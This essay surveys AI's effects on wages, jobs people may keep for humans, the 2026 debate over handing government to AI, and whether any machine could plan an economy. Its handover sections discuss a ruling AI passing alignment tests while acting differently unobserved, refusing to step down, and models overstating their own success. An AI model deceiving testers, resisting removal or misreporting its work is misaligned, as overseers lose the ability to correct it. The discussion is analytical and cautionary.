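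Wages could fall much sooner if companies could add AI workers faster than they could build factories and railways. If a is 0.6, increasing the number of workers tenfold with the same capital and technology would cut wages by 60%.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the surviving workers become scarcer, which pushes wages back up. Barnett points out that AI removes this floor. An AI could keep working for less than the price of a person's food, and demand for data-centre land could make that food more expensive. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, as he acknowledges, and don't come from the formula.

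People could still live well on such wages if they had other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer through investments and government payments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, so it has an obvious interest in this being true. *Life after work* compares humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. It calculates that if American GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

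There would probably be enough money to support people, but it might not reach everyone. Qatar's government pays its citizens, while the migrants who do most of the work do not get most of those benefits. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing might starve, though they think the risk is small in rich democracies. That assessment does not cover a farm worker with no savings in a poor country that has no AI companies to tax.

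### Why the models disagree

Restrepo seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that full automation cannot lower total wages, because a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. If they are worth more to the economy outside the zone, they must earn at least as much there as they would inside it.

But Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no compute, in a model where people and compute are the only resources. Korinek and Suh's model gives a similar result for that comparison, since wages after full automation are the same as if machines could do nothing. Wages in their model collapse from the high level they reach while machines do most of the work but still need human help. Today's workers already benefit from a lot of machinery, so their pay could fall a long way without contradicting Restrepo. For example, a farm in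 the zone would need tractors, and the tractors' owners might get a better price elsewhere.

The disagreement with Barnett comes from land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about the zone fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to a simulation in which some tasks always stay human, wages peak after about ten years and later fall to the return on capital, whereas without that resource they keep rising. The supply of land and minerals could therefore matter more for wages than whether machines can eventually do every task.

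Barnett is probably right about the very distant future, since land is limited and technology can't improve forever. For the next few decades, it matters more how quickly AI improves technology and how quickly companies can build chips, power stations and robots. None of these models can predict how fast these changes will happen, because the speed of at least some of them is an input to each model.

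### How much human work would matter

People would probably still do some work even if AI could do every role. Compute would have better uses than some of the work people do, and some customers may want a human anyway.

Comparative advantage does little to keep people in powerful positions. It leaves them the work where AI's time is worth least, which doesn't include managing a country's budget. If an AI could run a finance ministry even slightly better than a person, the gain would be worth far more than the chips it used. Any good reason to keep a human minister would have to be non-economic, such as who has the right to decide.

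Human labour would also lose most of its economic importance. Restrepo notes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after full automation hardly anything would change. Workers would then have little to gain from going on strike, which could weaken their political influence as well as their pay.

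## Jobs that people may want only humans to do

Apart from comparative advantage, people might keep some important jobs because customers or voters may refuse to let a machine do them, however cheap and capable it is. The economist Daniel Susskind, who has made the fullest case for this, begins by distinguishing an outcome from the process behind it. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. If a machine had painted an equally good ceiling, they could admire only the ceiling.

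Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a future in which superintelligence arrives safely and makes human labour obsolete. But people might still want human priests, prostitutes and politicians, Bostrom says in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025). Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call such positions "nostalgic jobs", which go to people simply because they are human, although a machine could do the work better and more cheaply.

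### Roles defined by who holds them

Some roles are human by definition. A computer can play better chess than anyone alive, but it can't be the human chess champion or a defendant's fellow citizen on a jury.

Parenthood is a harder case. Bi asked Bostrom to imagine a machine that was better than a parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving emotional support. Bostrom replied that replacing the parent with a superior robot would destroy a valuable existing relationship between two people, even if nobody noticed the swap. This is convincing for parents who already have children, but less so for parenthood in general, because a child raised by a machine from birth would have its existing relationship with the machine. Bostrom may have doubts too, since The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* describes him as "not so sure" that parenting would remain a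 refuge for humans.

These roles are real exceptions to the claim that machines could do any activity, but they narrow it very little, because they are exceptions only when the description of the activity includes the person doing it. Anyone can create more exceptions this way. For example, a machine that can bake bread still can't do "baking by a human baker". The claim still holds if it means that a machine could produce everything the activity produces, apart from the fact that a person did it.

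A machine could bake bread even if customers who prefer human bakers wouldn't buy it. Their preference affects only whether people would give a machine the job, so it isn't an exception to the claim that AI could fill every economic role.

### Chess after the computers won

Chess is the best-known case of people keeping a role after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov had wondered whether anyone would still sponsor or watch human matches after such a defeat. He later hoped that a person with a computer would remain stronger than a computer alone, but chess programs have improved so much that it is no longer clear the person adds anything.

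The Economist reports that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that video-game contests are a growing industry even though computers can easily beat people at those too. Chess fans can't be paying for the quality of the moves, since a phone can show them better ones. Susskind thinks they enjoy watching people push against human limits, which a machine doesn't have.

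Generalising from chess to hospitals would be risky. A patient with a suspicious lump badly needs the correct diagnosis and probably cares much less about who makes it, whereas nobody needs a chess game to produce a correct result. Chess also employs very few people at the top, because one match can entertain millions. And fans have to trust that the players aren't secretly getting their moves from a computer, which organisers work hard to prevent.

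### What customers want from a person

The human element might matter more in caring jobs. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. A machine might recognise better than any nurse that a dying man is frightened, but he may want the company of someone who will die one day too. This is the most plausible example of a service that machines couldn't provide, because what the carer feels matters to him as well as how the carer behaves. Whether a machine could ever provide it depends on whether machines can feel anything, which nobody knows.

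Susskind also warns that professionals tend to confuse how they work with what their clients want. Accountants valued the personal touch, but many clients just wanted to finish their tax returns and were happy to use software.

Customers sometimes prefer a machine. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of delivery services, reviews earlier research which found that people would rather buy embarrassing things, such as medicine for a sexual disease, from a robot because they feel it won't judge them. Customers of luxury services liked robots less than other customers did. The explanation was that they wanted to feel superior to whoever was serving them, and a robot didn't make them feel that way.

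Business decisions can be hard to interpret as well. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which tried more automation and fewer workers in its cafés, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay longer. Of these, only the notes need a human, and a machine could probably fake them.

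### Whether customers pay for it

People often say they would pay more for human work. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans. But people can say this without spending any money, so experiments with real purchases are better evidence.

One experiment provides some evidence that people may prefer human work. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, varying how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas concludes that buyers see anything involving AI as easy to reproduce, even if told that only one copy exists.

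Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a larger test and found no such advantage. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games by sending the same agent a single message. Buyers then bid their own money to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain original, under rules that made an honest bid the best strategy.

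In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. They offered more for professional designers' games than for amateurs', but still less than for the AI's. Knowing who had designed each game made almost no difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know and 6.0 cents among those who did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human designers either.

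The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a print hangs on the wall for years and visitors ask about it, while the games lasted about a minute and the buyers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that knowing the maker personally might matter, and that their results may not extend to stars in music or books. Still, a lot of commercial design is more like the games than the prints.

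To act on a preference for human work, people also need to know which work is human-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, and many who chose these pictures thought a human had made them.

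Labels identifying AI work would help, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which people liked a painting less after hearing that AI had made it. But the buyers of the computer games had labels, remembered them correctly for 93% of the games, and still offered more for the AI's work. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that makes small deliberate mistakes so that nobody will suspect it is a robot. For now, AI can pass as human much more easily in a text conversation than in person.

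### Work that people think a machine should not do

Some people object to machines doing certain work even if the machines would do it better. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate this objection from doubts about quality. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations, first for today's AI and then for an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

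The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when AI was described as better and cheaper than human workers. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance, and should fade if AI improves. The description made no difference to support for automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley also measured how far people thought using AI in a job was wrong whatever the benefits, and found that only a small group of occupations was off limits in this way.

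Some respondents who seem to object on principle may doubt that an AI could do the job well. They had to imagine an AI that was better than a human, which may be hard for someone who has never seen a machine comfort a crying toddler. They could also reject an AI therapist without having to pay for a human one. People do sometimes keep to their principles when it is expensive, but a survey can't show which objections would last.

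Criminal sentencing is one job that people might want to reserve for humans on principle. One argument is that only a person can take responsibility for sending someone to prison. Another is that a machine can imitate moral judgement but can't exercise it. The philosopher John Tasioulas adds that a human judge and a defendant share a rational nature, which creates a kind of solidarity between them. Korinek and Juelfs reply that an artificial judge could be more accurate and humane, without the inconsistency and discrimination of human courts. They add that insisting on inferior human work might come to look "brutish".

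Susskind says the answer depends on whether the objection to using machines concerns results. People who want a human judge because humans can explain their decisions are objecting on the basis of results, and machines may one day give better explanations than humans do. Doctors, for example, often fall back on instinct when pressed to explain a diagnosis. An objection that ignores results can survive any improvement in AI, but acting on it could cause serious harm. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison two in every 100 defendants and a machine wrongly imprisons one in every 1,000. Keeping the human judges would put 190 more innocent people in prison for every 10,000 defendants.

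### What the preference is worth

The cost of using a machine limits what people can earn for the same work. A preference for human workers raises that limit, but only by the extra amount customers will pay. If a machine can give a piano lesson for $2 and a family would pay $40 more for a human teacher, the teacher can charge up to $42. If the family would pay only 50% more, the teacher can charge up to $3. Human jobs are therefore much safer if the extra amount customers will pay stays large as machines get cheaper.

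Imas expects spending on human work to grow, because what people want changes as they get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, partly because people can eat only so much. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75% of such shifts between industries. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

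This is good evidence that rich people buy more services, but weaker evidence that they want humans to provide them. Wealthy parents pay for human tutors partly because human tutors have been the best available. If a machine taught better, some of those parents would switch.

Tastes could also change as people get used to machines. Susskind doubts that many patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, and suggests that people might even come to prefer some machine-made art. But people still watch humans play chess, almost thirty years after machines became better at it.

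The number of jobs preserved depends largely on whether people still want humans to provide care and teaching. A childcare worker can look after only a few children, while a chess champion can entertain millions of people at once. If parents kept insisting on humans, that alone would preserve a great deal of work. If the preference survived only for clergy and athletes, most people would have to make a living some other way.

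Korinek and Juelfs point out that customers also need enough income to pay for human services. A town of therapists who treated only each other would have no way to pay for electricity, so someone there would need income from investments or the government. If there were too few of these jobs, competition for them could push wages below what people need to live on, even if machines were barred from doing the work. Imas claims only that human services could remain a substantial part of rich economies even if workers' share of income falls, and is more worried about poor countries that depend on making goods for rich ones.

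These jobs might also go to different people than the ones who do well now. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests, only half jokingly, that people will get relationship-based jobs through relationships, since knowledge will no longer set anyone apart. An accountant who is good with figures but awkward with strangers could struggle to find work, because AI would handle the figures and customers would prefer someone more personable for the jobs that remain.

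## The case for letting AI govern, and the case against

A preference for human priests and piano teachers would save some jobs, but whether AI should run the country is a separate question. People who build AI and people who write about it began arguing openly about that question in the autumn of 2026. Critics call support for handing final decisions to AI "handoverism".

### Government as a service

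The best-known defence of a handover is *Against Against Handover*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in October 2026. Alexander treats the state as a service provider. He argues that a city would have good reason to use machines if they collected refuse better than people, and that the same reasoning would favour replacing legislators if machines made better laws.

Handoverists think people should keep putting themselves first, and that aligned AI in positions of control may be the best way to do so. Alexander distinguishes this from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, but it has a few defenders. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "an intermediary step" on the way to AI.

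Alexander's argument is strongest where bad government does obvious harm. If a ministry builds a flood barrier in the wrong place, the families who lose their homes gain nothing from knowing that a human chose the site.

Refuse collection is an easy case, though, because everyone wants the bins emptied. Legislators also decide what the state's services are for, which can mean weighing the interests of pensioners against those of parents. A supporter could reply that AI would be better at finding out what people want. Each voter makes one choice every few years, from which a government learns almost nothing about whether that voter would wait longer for a hip operation to keep the village school open. A superintelligence could ask everyone in detail. But it would still have to choose when their answers conflicted, and people on the losing side might care who made the choice.

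Some people accept a handover only as a last resort. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option for humanity. He thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone would die. Unlike Alexander's argument, this one doesn't require AI to govern well, but it fails if people have any better choice.

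### Five ways to do it

*Against Against Handover* describes five possible arrangements, which Parekh lists in order. All but the last have names that refer to something familiar in politics, and the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Arrangement | What the name suggests | What people would probably still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | A guardian of the constitution, like the Turkish army that removed elected governments in the name of Kemal Atatürk's principles | Ordinary politics, within limits they could not vote away |
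| President Claude | An AI as head of the executive | Who sits in parliament and, if the office has a fixed term, whether the AI stays |
| Parliament of Angels | Many well-meaning AIs that debate and pass laws | At most, whose interests each AI represents |
| Night Watchman | A minimal state that protects people from violence and theft | Nearly everything except the use of force |
| God | One AI that directs the whole of society | Whether to start it |

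Teslo and Parekh both think Alexander prefers the last arrangement. He imagines that people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned, and asks why they shouldn't tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The arrangements differ in how much AI would do and in how easily people could remove it, and an AI that does more isn't always harder to remove. An AI president might make thousands of decisions a week and still lose an election. An AI night watchman would interfere with daily life far less, but if it controlled all the weapons, nobody could dismiss it. Someone who wants to keep human freedom might still prefer the watchman, but the president is the better choice for anyone who wants to be able to correct mistakes.

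*AI 2040*, a proposal that prominent members of the AI safety community published in July 2026, describes AI entering employment and then government, ending with a final transfer of decisions to AI. Teslo calls it the most concrete account of a handover and complains that others are hard to find.

### How many people want this

Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some form of handover, and that the share is larger among people in core roles inside the companies. These figures are rough, since she based them on conversations and had been in San Francisco for three weeks. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with a lot of influence in AI safety and at Anthropic.

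Some of the people counted as supporters expect a handover to AI but don't necessarily favour it. Parekh describes Alexander as welcoming a handover if the AI is aligned, while Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a "handoff". Elon Musk, who worried in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors, now seems resigned to it. Counting all of them as supporters makes the view look more popular than it is.

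The people building AI may also feel unable to stop. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo saying that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop themselves. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon gives one explanation. He says opposing a handoff is easy in principle, but organisations that bet on AI have done best for decades, and they end up handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal.

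### Self-determination and consent

Teslo's main objection is that even a handover that went well would end human self-determination. People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that others steer. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. The service argument doesn't resolve this objection, because people couldn't change supplier or complain to anyone with power over it, as customers normally can.

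A supporter might point out that most people have very little say now, since one vote in an electorate of 40 million almost never changes who governs. But voters can remove a government together, and under the God arrangement they couldn't. Whether people have a right to that power even when they use it badly depends on disputed theories of legitimate rule.

The essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, arguing that nobody could ever align an AI perfectly with humanity because humanity has no single will for it to follow. Even one person has competing wishes. Someone may want to quit smoking and also want a cigarette, and a ruler who serves one of those wishes frustrates the other. Societies have the same kind of conflict on a much larger scale. Zhou concludes that no settlement lets everyone win, so "a permanent peace means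 permanent losers", and that the losers would be right to resist.

This is a good argument against making any settlement permanent, but it also applies to human rulers. Parliaments overrule people with conflicting wishes too, and we accept this largely because the losers can try again at the next election. If an AI government could be voted out the same way, Zhou's argument against it would be much weaker. Zhou would still object, because he thinks no single authority deserves trust over all those wills, and because he himself does not consent. His refusal is reason enough not to hand over his own affairs, but a law normally stands even when a citizen doesn't consent to it.

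Zhou's evidence about current AI may be more worrying than his philosophy. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 identified him as the author of his unpublished essays, and it could often identify him from only ten or twelve of his messages to a chatbot. A government with this ability could identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet against it. Zhou also complains that AI is making everyone's writing and presentations sound alike. If citizens drafted their objections with the same model that governed them, those objections might repeat the government's own opinions.

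### The silent consensus

Some of the most prominent opposition comes from OpenAI. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry had settled into a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), this consensus came from a shared intuition that the change was inevitable, and few in the industry had argued that it would be good.

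Ball cites the labour market as evidence against inevitability. He says that if believers in the consensus had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have expected far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but weaker evidence about where things will end up, since firms can be slow to use what machines can already do. Ball admits he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI started to beat those run by people, he says, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to "go out the window".

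That is a large concession, because competition between companies is one of the main reasons to expect the consensus to come true. Ball wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and complains that the industry has no positive vision of future institutions. He published a version of the lecture as an essay in November. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

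However, the company's leaders soon took a similar position. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told *The New York Times* on 18 November that he and the president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea", as reported in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). They differed about the risks and safeguards. Twelve days later they published a joint statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

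The statement's two principles are that the limits should evolve over time and that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before AI passes each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of having no limits. That is harsh on the second principle, which could stop a company if someone independent judged its safeguards. It seems about right for the first, because a limit that evolves can rise whenever a company has something better to release.

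Measuring the gap between AI and people is also hard. The statement refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might track a model's general ability, but a parliament couldn't use it to determine whether the model could manipulate ministers. The gap could also change if people became more capable by using AI, as Ball hopes they will.

A limit on how far AI can surpass people wouldn't defeat Alexander's argument, because an AI only slightly better than the best human finance minister would still do the job better. The limit would mainly help with safety, since people have a better chance of stopping a system that is not far ahead of them.

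OpenAI also has a commercial reason to support human control. It says in its statement that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and its strongest rival was being accused of wanting to give control away.

### Amodei's denial

Those accusations reached a wide audience on 25 November, when Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this would put people on a slippery slope to giving up free will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he believed in surrendering free will and called the suggestion absurd. He said his essays constantly stressed the need for "AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

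Mowshowitz thinks this is consistent with Amodei's other public statements and that the Axios report was unfair. Programmers surrender "some decision-making power" whenever they let an AI agent choose how to fix a bug. The dispute is about who makes the final decisions, and the report made that unclear.

Critics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rely partly on a 2023 company slide that came out in a lawsuit. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes the slide's vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the company ever fully approved the slide. It is decent evidence that somebody at Anthropic liked the idea, but poor evidence of what Amodei thinks now.

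Williams does not believe the denial. He says support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Amodei once said the closest picture of a good future was the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels in which benevolent AIs called Minds run everything and humans live very comfortably. Zhou reads Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as describing a similar future, in which AI does everything essential. Amodei's admiration for such a future makes Williams's suspicion understandable, though it isn't the same as planning to transfer power.

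Amodei's wording also leaves room for some kinds of handover. Requiring democratic processes to govern AI rules out the God arrangement, at least once it has begun. It doesn't obviously rule out President Claude, since a country could lawfully elect and remove an AI. Amodei's denial would be clearer if he named the decisions on which AI should never have the last word, even if voters wanted it to.

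Lovely instead objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. This objection applies just as much to OpenAI, whatever its executives say about human control. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has since set out a five-part proposal for AI legislation, along with steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Such laws would give voters some say over how companies build AI, but would come rather late for those who didn't want it built.

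### Whether anyone could check the ruler

Alexander's preferred arrangement begins only after people have determined that the AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how they could ever do that. People could easily be satisfied that an AI is aligned and still be wrong, just as they have been satisfied with many rulers who turned out badly.

One approach is to test the AI on many decisions and look for bad ones. Suppose it makes 10,000 test decisions and every one is good. By a standard statistical rule, the testers can then be 95% confident that its rate of bad decisions is below about 3 in 10,000. An AI making a million decisions a year could still make up to 300 bad ones at that rate, and one of those might be about whether to start a war.

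Even this assumes that the AI's real decisions resemble the test ones, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Both are doubtful for an AI that governs. People could switch it off during the tests but might not be able to once it was in power, so no test can reproduce the most important situation. An AI that wanted power would also have a strong reason to pass the tests.

Looking inside the AI would be better than watching its behaviour, but developers can't yet explain why a model makes a given choice. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because models sometimes overstate their own success, as they did in Epoch AI's research test.

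Supporters can fairly say that nobody verifies the intentions of human rulers either, since voters choose a president based on speeches and a past record. But a human president needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, leaves office eventually, and can't copy themselves into every ministry. These limits make it less important to know what the president wants. Handing government over to AI would remove most of them, so it would require far better evidence of good intentions than any election provides.

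The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones and keeping them too weak to endanger the world. This could catch a lot of bad behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the monitors themselves can be trusted. They might share the faults of the systems they watch, especially if the same company trained both.

Nobody can yet honestly say that the condition for Alexander's God has been met. Alexander could accept this and still be right about what people should do if it is ever met.

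### Whether people could take control back

Under some of the arrangements, people could take back control by law. Parliament could end an AI president's term just as it can dismiss a finance minister. But taking back control also requires people who can enforce the law and people who know how to govern. After 30 years of excellent AI government, the last officials who had written a budget would have retired. If machines also ran the police, enforcing the law that ended the AI's term would depend on the AI's cooperation.

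People can count on a governing AI to step down when asked only if they have judged its alignment correctly. An aligned AI probably would step down, but one they had wrongly judged to be aligned might refuse when they badly needed to remove it.

Reversibility also has a drawback that opponents of a handover tend to overlook, which is that people can dismiss a good ruler for bad reasons. A majority might vote out an AI president because it had protected an unpopular minority. A Kemalist AI is presumably meant to prevent this, since voters can't remove it in order to do something terrible. Supporters of a handover have to choose between an AI that voters can remove when it makes mistakes and one that can protect people from their own mistakes.

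Handing power to AI would be difficult and perhaps impossible to reverse, which is a strong argument for waiting. A society that waits can still hand over power later. In the meantime, people would go on suffering from bad government, and some would die of diseases that a better-run country might have cured. But those losses would have to be very large to justify a permanent decision on the evidence available now.

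### Whether there is a stable alternative

The argument for waiting depends on people still being in charge while they wait, which Mowshowitz doubts. He thinks a handover is a bad outcome, but that every alternative he has heard, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He sums up the position of most AI companies and their leaders as "The Plan is No Plan", saying they know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer.

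Barak's proposal to keep aligned AI ahead of misaligned AI requires a limit on how fast AI improves. According to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. OpenAI's proposal has the same problem, since a company that respected the limit would fall behind one that didn't.

Parekh offers a more hopeful picture, in which billions of AIs work for eight billion people and no single system is in charge. This would avoid the dangers of a single ruler, but the AIs would constantly get into disputes on their owners' behalf over contracts, land or the use of a port. If there were too many disputes for human judges to settle, the obvious solution would be an AI court, and final decisions would start moving to AI again.

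According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He objects to campaigning mainly for SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which asks people at AI companies to quit and warn the public even if rivals carry on. He wants to keep open a Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

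Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues against this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says Plan C is equivalent to a nationalist plan to dominate the world with AI, because both depend on the good side getting there first and both speed up the race. Plan C also makes a handover more likely to be rushed. A company with a six-month lead would have at most six months to check its AI, and its staff would know that waiting longer meant losing.

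Mowshowitz hasn't found a stable alternative, but he hasn't shown that none exists. His own exception, a ban on superintelligence, isn't obviously stable either. Like a limit on superintelligence's speed, a ban works only if the United States and China both keep to it and can check on each other. A ban would be simpler to enforce than a speed limit, because inspectors could draw the line well below superintelligence and would not have to keep moving it. The research group Apollo Research has proposed a more modest first step, that AI companies report to the government how much of their own research they have automated.

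Unless one country imposed its AI on the others by force, a handover would also require governments to agree on whose AI should rule and what it should value, an issue its supporters rarely dwell on. China is unlikely to accept rule by an American company's AI, however well the company says it has tested it, and the United States is just as unlikely to accept a Chinese one. If governments could overcome these objections and reach an agreement, they could probably also agree to stop building such AI.

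## Whether any machine could know enough to run a society

Scott Alexander's case for a handover depends on superintelligent AI governing better than people do. Some critics doubt that it could, however clever, because they think running a society takes knowledge that nobody can collect in one place. Economists have argued about this since the 1920s in debates over socialism, and computers came into those debates surprisingly early.

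### Prices and equations

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state would have no sensible way to decide how to use its resources. Suppose it has to choose between two designs for a power station, one that needs more copper and one that needs more steel. A private firm would compare their costs. But a state that owns all the copper and steel never buys or sells them, so they have no market price, and its planners can't tell which design is more wasteful.

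In theory, planners could calculate the missing prices by solving a huge set of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners didn't need to solve the equations. They could start with any prices, raise those of goods in shortage, lower those of goods in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand.

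Thirty years later, Lange thought computers had made even that unnecessary. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", and called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age". But he also accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against what shoppers bought. He mainly wanted computers for long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide. His example was that nobody wants a television set until there is a television industry.

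Hayek's better objection was about where the numbers come from. In a 1945 essay, he pointed out that a lot of useful knowledge is local and soon goes out of date. A shipping agent earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and by the time that fact reached a ministry it would be worthless. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. If a tin mine closes, tin gets more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

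Modern technology has weakened the part of this objection that concerns ships. Sensors can report empty cargo space every minute, and a superintelligence could read all the reports. Unspoken knowledge is harder to collect, though machines have learned some skills that nobody could write down. The hardest case is knowledge that exists only once somebody acts. A baker who wonders whether a street could support a second bakery can't look up the answer, and the customers don't know it either, so somebody has to open the shop to find out. A machine could do that too, but like the baker, it would have to risk money and would sometimes lose it.

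### How long a plan would take to compute

The statistician Cosma Shalizi asks how long it would take planners to compute the best possible plan if they somehow had all the data (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012).

The planners want to choose how much of each good to produce so that the total value is as high as possible, without using more labour, land or steel than the country has. If doubling the inputs always doubles the output, this is a linear programming problem, a type of problem that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. The number of steps that the fastest general methods need is proportional to:

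(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planners will accept. If n and m grow together, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5. Accepting a larger error saves very little time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, planning for that many takes about 6 × 10^24 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of a top supercomputer, would finish in about 70 days.

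That might be tolerable for an annual plan, but a plan that ignores where and when goods are delivered wouldn't be much use. Someone who is cold in Moscow this winter isn't helped by a coat in Smolensk, or by one that arrives in May. The planners therefore have to treat the same coat at different places and dates as different goods. If this makes n a thousand times larger, the number of steps grows about 30 billion times, and the same computer would need 6 billion years.

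Shalizi's own estimate is more favorable to planners. Commercial software could already solve some problems with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. He generously cut this to one second, and found that a problem a thousand times larger would take about a thousand years. The gap between a few minutes on a desktop and 70 days on a supercomputer shows how much the formula can overstate the work, because it gives an upper limit that covers the hardest problems of a given size. Most real problems are easier.

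### Shortcuts

Real economies are easier to plan partly because most goods have little to do with each other. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example of steelworks, which don't use yogurt. Mathematicians call such a problem sparse, and an algorithm can solve it far faster by skipping the missing connections.

In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott uses an algorithm to produce a balanced plan, meaning one in which every industry gets the inputs it needs. The algorithm's running time grows only as n log n. For example, suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and people want 100 tonnes of steel. That requires 50 tonnes of coal, which requires 5 more tonnes of steel, which requires another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The extra amounts shrink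 quickly, and the totals settle at about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal.

Markets also have a shortcut. Shalizi cites Rob Axtell's result that people trading in pairs get close to prices that balance supply and demand in time that grows as n². The table compares the three methods on the same computer, again ignoring constant factors and logarithms of the error.

| Method | 12 million goods | 12 billion goods |
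|---|---|---|
| Best plan, general method (n^3.5) | 70 days | 6 billion years |
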